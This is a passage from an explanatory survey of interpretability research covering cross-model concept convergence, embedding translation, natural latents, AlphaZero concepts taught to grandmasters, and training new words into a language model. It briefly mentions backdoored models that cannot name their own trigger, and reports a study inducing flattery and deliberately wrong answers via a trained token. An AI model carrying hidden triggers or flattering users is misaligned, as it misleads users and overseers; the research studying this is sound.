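Some information outside the J-space can enter it on request, as the length of a line can. But the model then outputs only a number, such as 46, without describing the curve it used to keep count. Other information may not be available on request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show in response to a particular trigger. The model may be unable to identify the trigger when asked, even if researchers can find it in the activations by other means.

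## Whether separately trained networks share concepts

Each translation so far has concerned a single network. If separately trained networks learn the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect the world or the training data more than chance details of one training run. People learn from the same world, so they may have these concepts too.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained networks share procedures but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge on a common form. The networks trained on S₅ fit the weak version better, since they contained the same kinds of parts but used different matrix representations.

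### Translating embeddings without paired examples

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector and places texts with similar meanings close together. Two models can give the same text unrelated vectors. For the models Granite and GTR, for example, the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same text is −0.03. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can still learn to translate one model's vectors into another's without any text that both models have embedded.

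Their method, vec2vec, starts from a million vectors per model, computed from different passages. One small network per model carries its vectors into a common space, a shared network processes them there, and another small network per model carries them out again. Training imposes four requirements:

1. Translated vectors should look like real ones. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and the translator trains to defeat it. A similar contest takes place in the common space.
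2. A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
3. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
4. Translation should preserve how similar any two vectors are.

With only the first requirement, a translator could swap football and cookery, as long as the translated vectors looked realistic as a group. The fourth rules out most such swaps because they would disturb the similarities. When the researchers dropped either the third or the fourth requirement for one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

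To score a translation, the researchers embedded new texts with both models and checked whether each translated vector was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. Random ranking would place the right vector about 4,096th on average.

| Translation | Test texts | Average cosine similarity | Closest vector is right | Average rank of the right vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Wikipedia answers and user queries | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
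| E5 to GTR | Same | 0.74 | 82% | 2.6 |
| Granite to GTE | Same | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Granite to GTE | Medical records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |
| Granite to CLIP | Wikipedia answers and user queries | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | Same | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

The medical records show that a high cosine similarity is weak evidence of a good translation. The perfect scores that Jha and colleagues report for some other pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those models were built from the same older model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly before any translation. The strongest evidence for shared concepts comes from unrelated text models, such as Granite and GTR. CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, was much harder to translate.

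Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The published scores come from the best of several runs. In one test, 50,000 vectors from one of the two unrelated models gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%.

The translations preserved some meaning along with the geometry. Jha and colleagues fed translated vectors to a tool that reconstructs texts from embeddings. For the best pair of models, another language model judged that the reconstructions revealed some information from 80% of 50 company emails. A leaked database of vectors can therefore expose private text even if nobody knows which model produced the vectors.

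Because vec2vec uses neural networks as its map, the warning about powerful maps applies. But the map was trained without matched pairs of vectors, so it could not memorise the matches, and its accuracy on new texts must depend on structure that the two spaces share. A simpler map would be even better evidence, and a follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations. However, the successful cases all involve text, and the researchers' conjecture covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input.

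### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Jha and colleagues took their idea from a bolder proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in training data, objective and type of input. Its name refers to Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. A photograph and a written description of a bicycle are two views of one object, so a vision model and a language model might end up with similar representations of it.

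The best-known evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The paper compared which pictures a vision model placed close together with which captions a language model placed close together. The groupings matched more closely when the language model was more capable.

### Two measures of agreement on five items

Whether networks "converge" depends on how researchers measure agreement. Suppose two invented networks each place five items along a line.

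| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all items. With k = 1, the overlap here is perfect because, in both networks, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are car and bus, and ship's nearest neighbour is bus.

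Global measures compare the whole arrangement. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two networks' complete tables of similarities between items. For items on a line, it equals the squared correlation of their positions. Subtracting the average position gives (−4, −3, −1, 0, 8) for network A and (−7, −6, 6, 5, 2) for network B. Then

CKA = (28 + 18 − 6 + 0 + 16)² / (90 × 150) = 56² / 13,500 ≈ 0.23,

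where 90 and 150 are the sums of the squared positions. The maximum is 1. The score is low because network A sets the ship apart from everything else, while network B mainly separates animals from vehicles.

If we randomly shuffled the labels in network B, both measures would average 0.25. So the two networks agree perfectly by one measure and no better than chance by the other.

The chance level of CKA also depends on the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, five items can all be equally far apart. If both networks arrange them that way, CKA is 1 however we match the items, so a perfect score would not be evidence that the networks share concepts. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for n items in any number of dimensions, so it is still one in four here.

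### Calibration against chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this affects real comparisons. More capable models tend to have longer activation vectors, which raises the CKA they would reach by chance. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a deeper model is more likely to get a high score by chance.

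Their correction estimates how high a score chance could produce:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures.
2. Compare all pairs of layers again and record the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times (200 in their main tests) and find a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

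A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other global measures behaved similarly, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of language models with video models gave the same pattern.

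The models agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours. They leave open why models would agree on neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

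### Whether agreement extends beyond neighbours

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a measure that is global but ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

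For the five items, network A's tree has the links cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus and bus–ship. Network B's tree has cat–dog, dog–ship, ship–bus and bus–car. The two trees share three of their four links.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. With a mild penalty for these differences, 83% of the calibrated tree overlap and 86% of the neighbour overlap remained. With a penalty a hundred times as strict, less than 6% of either remained, and the growth with model size flattened. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

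The October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), questions the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (unless two distances are equal). In the example, the three matching links are the nearest-neighbour links, and the only link between animals and vehicles differs. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

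### Whether calibration caused the loss

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that produced the reported score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.25. A larger model scores 0.50, but one of its other layers has so many effective dimensions that the threshold rises to 0.40, and its calibrated score is only 0.17.

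They tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between language model size and CKA with vision models, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in families where the chance level rose at least as fast as the score. It remained in Pythia, where the score rose faster. When the researchers compared fixed layers (the middle or the last) instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families.

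This shows that calibration can cause the loss, but not that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed again. Rescaling the vectors in a simpler way also reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, for both CKA and neighbour overlap. Global convergence remains an open question, and the evidence for growing local agreement is less secure than a single correlation of 0.85 suggests.

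Two networks' representations may match locally but not globally because the networks learn the same order of distances but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens in an idealised model with two different training objectives. In real vision and language models, however, differences in stretching explained almost none of the mismatch that remained after simple rescaling. Most of that mismatch came from differences in the order itself.

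### How much vision and language models share

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it fell sharply on much larger sets of images when the number of neighbours stayed fixed. Shi and colleagues confirmed the effect. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. The models' representations match much better on coarse distinctions than on fine ones. In a small collection, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might be other animals, whereas in a large one they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which a caption may not mention. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster than the measured overlap, which therefore went from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance.

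Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the trend towards greater agreement. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions but 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut these descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Scores on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, perhaps because pictures contain little information about arithmetic.

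Herbst and colleagues also report that, on the Wikipedia data, the best pair of layers from a vision model and a language model shared 14% of their ten nearest neighbours, where chance would give 1%. Two vision models shared up to 54%, and two language models about 50%. With better captions, separately trained vision and language models shared over 30%, more than the image and text halves of CLIP, which are trained to match pictures to captions. Most of the agreement fitted into about 100 dimensions, out of the thousands in a language model's activations. Even the most successful comparisons therefore support only a partly shared set of distinctions, far from a single common representation.

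### Natural latents

Measurements on existing models cannot guarantee that the next model will share their concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee one learner's concept can be translated into another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, called a latent. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two small patches in a photograph of a bicycle, and Alice's latent Λ could be the bicycle's colour. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

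- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). If Alice knows that the bicycle is red, one patch tells her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to determine Λ. Alice can read the colour from either patch.

The theorem assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is then a function of Bob's, whatever else Bob's contains. This is because both patches reveal the colour, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the patches share, so it must determine the colour.

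The converse also holds. Bob could choose X₁ itself as a latent, because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. Translation is then guaranteed only if Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone. By the same argument, her latent must also be computable from X₂ alone, which gives redundancy.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose Bob's latent records the colour and a scratch that is visible only in the first patch. Anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's, but Alice's contains no information about the scratch. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

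Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem still applies when its conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch's majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Once the second batch is known, the uncertainty about that result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. Translating in the other direction fails, because a majority of heads is compatible with many biases.

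The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. It can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, distant portions are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to find such variables useful, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for how the parts are related and the largest that can be determined from each part.

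They do not test either condition on a trained network. They cite the 2024 Platonic results and successes in merging separate models as motivation, but neither line of work measures mediation or redundancy. The theorem also requires networks to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, whereas real networks' predictions differ.

Even if a network met the conditions, translating it could be hard. The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but that function could be as complicated as the lookup tables in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't show where in the activations to find either latent. Natural latents therefore help explain why some concepts ought to be shared, but they don't provide a translation map.

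### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

Two networks can share concepts that differ from people's. For example, both might group huskies with wolves because photographs of either animal often contain snow, while a person who knows dogs would group huskies with other dogs. Networks could also share a distinction that people don't make.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a more general argument based on what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, the state could represent "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or horse in poor light". The state correlates with the same inputs under either interpretation. Finding a second network with the same pattern doesn't help, because its state is equally ambiguous. Landau and Keren argue that the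 content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state. Neighbour overlap and CKA compare activations without intervening on them, so they cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

Training on text that people wrote is another reason for language models to develop similar concepts. It makes them more likely to share human concepts, but it also makes the similarity between models weaker evidence that those concepts come from reality itself.

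A direct test would compare a network with people's judgements of which things are alike. The colour experiment by Modell and colleagues comes close, because it compares a model with the colour wheel, which resembles the wheel recovered from such judgements. The model matched the order of the colours well but the distances between them only weakly, which resembles the agreement Gröger and colleagues found among networks. However, the colour result comes from one model and one simple domain, and colour has an agreed human standard, which concepts such as fairness or danger lack.

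Networks can also be compared with brains. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which researchers fitted linear maps from a model's embeddings to brain recordings. The model's speech embeddings best predicted activity in hearing areas, and its language embeddings best predicted activity in language areas. As with a probe, a good fit shows that the embeddings contain information related to brain activity, but the person and the model may still group things differently. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that fits with many dimensions can exaggerate the similarity between models and brains, so these comparisons also need a test against chance.

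## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept that only a machine has from examples, even if they have no word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with a chess program in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched the program's activations for concepts missing from human games, then used chess puzzles to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players. Been Kim, one of the researchers, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets.

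### A program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best.

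McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have learned these concepts from people. Language models, by contrast, may share concepts with people because they are trained on human writing.

Chess suits a search for unfamiliar concepts because centuries of study and recorded games provide a good record of what people know about it. Programs have also been stronger than the best players for decades, so people could plausibly learn something from them. Chess players already learn new ideas by solving puzzles on a theme, so a teacher can show them an idea without naming it.

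### From lines of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and they look for concepts that explain a plan lasting several moves.

AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If the preferred line was chosen because it increases some quality, the vector v for that quality should give higher scores to the positions along the preferred line than to those along a rejected one. The researchers therefore solve

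minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t.

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also use rejected lines that branch off later, and they skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

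A small invented example has only two neurons:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After two moves | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

The first neuron is more active in the preferred line both times, while the second is more active once and less active once. We require the preferred line to lead by at least 1, since otherwise v = (0, 0) would satisfy every inequality. The smallest solution is then v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second neuron no weight.

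Schut and colleagues found many of their vectors in a layer with 16,384 neurons, far more than the number of inequalities that one position supplies. Some vector will almost always satisfy those inequalities, so it has to be tested on other positions.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

To find candidate concepts, the researchers selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). They then filtered the resulting vectors twice.

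The first filter asks whether another program can learn the concept:

1. The researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the same vector favours AlphaZero's preferred line over a rejected one.
2. They choose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. It must agree with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes used for testing.
3. They train the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes.
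4. They test it on the others.

Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on prototypes. A student learned as much about a concept from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

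The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play rather than what they know, so a plan they understand but rarely choose could pass it.

### The queen moves away from the attack

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, on White's back row, and begins to regroup its pieces on the left.

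According to AlphaZero, the new plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The move looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on the king, and the plan is slow enough to give Black time to respond. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

In another prototype, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better. White would be lost without the pawn on that square.

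Provoking a weakness and making a sacrifice are both familiar ideas, but their combination in this kind of position surprised the players. The researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the prototypes of this concept have in common. They measured its links to concepts that already have names and found connections with controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of the concept but don't define it.

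### Four grandmasters before and after

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player solved puzzles without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last phases, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first and last phases lasted two hours each, and the middle phase lasted one hour.

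| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the counts imply 9 points.)

The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one called a plan "not natural". They also found the positions very complicated, and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

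### How much the scores establish

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error seems too small, because thirteen whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average is still well above zero, but it is much less certain than reported. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

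A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply have learned to expect strange, quiet moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but it would be better to test it. Other grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as some of the student programs trained on random positions, and then attempt the same final puzzles. There are few world champions, but slightly weaker grandmasters could take part.

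It is also uncertain what the players learned. AlphaZero's vector selects the positions, and the player completes the translation by working out what they share. Many different ideas fit four positions, so a player could form one that only partly matches AlphaZero's concept and still gain a few points. Without a stated definition, nobody can compare the two ideas directly. More puzzles would help distinguish them, especially ones in which similar ideas lead to different moves.

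The vector has been tested less well than its prototypes. The student programs and the grandmasters both learned from prototype positions and moves, so their progress suggests that these positions have something in common. Showing that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose a plan would require an intervention.

Schut and colleagues assume that concepts are linear, and they accept that they may therefore have missed non-linear ones. They also accept that a plan may depend on several concepts at once.

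Even so, the study is unusual because it tested whether a translation was useful to people. The players had to choose moves in positions they had never seen, which is a more demanding test than asking them to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

### Human concepts in the layers of a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked instead for human concepts inside a chess network. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a written description of the board and a candidate move.

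Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts, including knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight) and control of the centre. Probes on the early layers they examined (2 and 5) reached accuracies of up to 85%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations as the network's processing becomes more specialised for winning.

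We would also expect this drop if the network only changed the format of its information. Two of the three types of probe read only the vector at the token for the candidate move. In late layers, that vector has to support a prediction about the move. Information about outposts could have moved to other tokens or taken a non-linear form, or the network could have discarded it after using it.

The third type of probe reads all the tokens, but its failure in deep layers is only weak evidence that the information is missing, so it does not rule out the first of these possibilities. This probe scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess positions, while the best simple probe scored 77–86%. It receives everything the simple probes receive and could in principle copy them, so its low scores must partly reflect how hard it was to train.

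The high scores in early layers are also ambiguous. They may partly reflect what the probes can compute from the written description of the board, and there is no comparison with an untrained network to check this.

Other chess networks do not show a general loss of human concepts with depth. In AlphaZero, the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) is clearest in the middle to late layers, according to the summary of McGrath and colleagues' work in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). The preprint by Schut and colleagues reports scores of 90–92% for strategic concepts in AlphaZero's late layers. Those concepts come from the same collection of test positions that Lomasov and colleagues used, but the two studies measured success differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) observed distinct phases of computation across the layers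 of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which is consistent with the idea that a network reorganises its information from layer to layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites work that used a newer dictionary method to find tactical concepts in a chess transformer.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. When probes trained on ordinary chess were tested on these positions, the best method's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers describe the general drop as 10–20%, but the accuracies they list fell by only about 1 to 12 percentage points.

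They take this as a sign that the network memorised patterns rather than learning principles. The network plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, which supports this interpretation. But the probes were also trained on ordinary positions, so they may have picked up patterns that don't carry over to Chess960 even if the network's own representation does. Training the probes on Chess960 instead also gave low scores, but with only 40 positions per concept, this is weak evidence.

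The study therefore shows that six human concepts become harder to read at one place in the network, but not that non-human concepts replaced them. To show that, researchers would have to look for the new concepts directly, as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero.

### Later attempts to teach people

Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes a model that teaches a superhuman chess concept in conversation. The model would give examples and quiz the learner to find gaps in their understanding. The final test would be whether the learner can tell if the concept applies to a new position. This would measure understanding more directly than asking for a move, because a learner can choose the right move for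 the wrong reason.

A larger experiment by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, included a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Its 1,155 participants collected points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy in under five minutes. People tend to avoid losses, and only 1 of the 600 participants in the 15 groups without machines discovered it.

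In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each later generation consisted only of people, who each chose a player from the previous generation to watch and copy. The strategy reached people in all 15 groups and survived to the last generation in 9. Players in the last generation of the mixed groups still scored 229 points more on average than those in the all-human groups, although they had watched only other people play.

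About 30–50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed groups mentioned deliberately accepting losses when they described their approach. Examples alone can therefore produce knowledge that people can state. But this strategy, though hard to discover, was easy to understand and fits in one short sentence made of familiar ideas. AlphaZero's concepts seem to be hard both to discover and to understand.

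People need a definition to learn some other concepts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a concept about relations from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they were given a definition that a program had learned. Unlike AlphaZero, that program stored what it learned as logical rules, so its output could serve as a definition.

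Teaching a concept takes a good explanation as well as a definition. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a fault in a circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models translated the rules into English. The researchers compared 62 people who read these explanations with 42 who read short explanations by experts and 40 who had only practice and feedback. The three groups' performance on new problems did not differ significantly.

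Among the 56 people who started well, the expert explanations helped with circuits, while the machine-written ones did no better than practice alone. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Language model judges had rated the machine-written explanations higher than simpler, hand-made ones that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written texts were too long and complex for a fairly simple task.

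*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that the strongest test of an AI's explanation is whether scientists who learn from it can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were previously beyond them. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly compare two DeepMind systems by what people have learned from them. They cite evidence that people have played the game Go significantly better since AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat a world champion. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person can, but its discoveries have not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

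## New words for distinctions that people lack

AlphaZero's chess concepts have no names, so grandmasters could study them only through examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need names for the concepts that only machines have, and that researchers should coin them.

### The case for coining words

One argument for new words is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". People may assume from the name that the neuron responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind them that it probably responds to something slightly different.

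New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Suppose researchers had a word, "good-M", for a model's own standard of a good answer, and found that this standard matched theirs except that it favored longer answers. They could then ask for a short good-M answer.

Words that survive in a language tend to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. English has no word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table, and it has few words as vague as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues think that interpretability research often misses this middle level. A complete account of a network's circuits is too detailed for people to use, and a test of its outputs gives them too little information about how it will behave in other situations.

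The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its argument supports. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They explain the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong* in a line of English each, although they add that the usual one-word translation of *jeong*, "affection", doesn't do it justice. Their case for new words is therefore about convenience, which can matter a great deal in practice. Two chess players would struggle to discuss a game if they had to define a fork every time they mentioned one.

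### Training a single word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to give a language model a new word and ask what it means:

1. The researchers add a token to the model's vocabulary. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. The new token's embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word.
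2. They freeze everything else in the model.
3. They collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and add a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word.
4. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the first kind of answer more likely.
5. The researchers ask the model what the word means, a step they call self-verbalization.
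6. They put the model's explanation in place of the word and check whether it has the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

For step 4, let Δ(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y. The loss is then

L = −log σ(β[Δ(wanted) − Δ(unwanted)]) − log σ(βΔ(wanted)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards a wider gap between the two answers. The second prevents training from widening the gap simply by making both answers less likely. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

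The main experiment used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and seven concepts. For each concept, the researchers trained a word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They scored the result by how much of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

score = (result − ordinary) / (examples − ordinary).

Ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the examples of short answers averaged 90. The new word for short answers scored 105%, meaning that it reduced the average length by 105% of the difference between the two, to about 55 words.

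| Concept | New word | Model's description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

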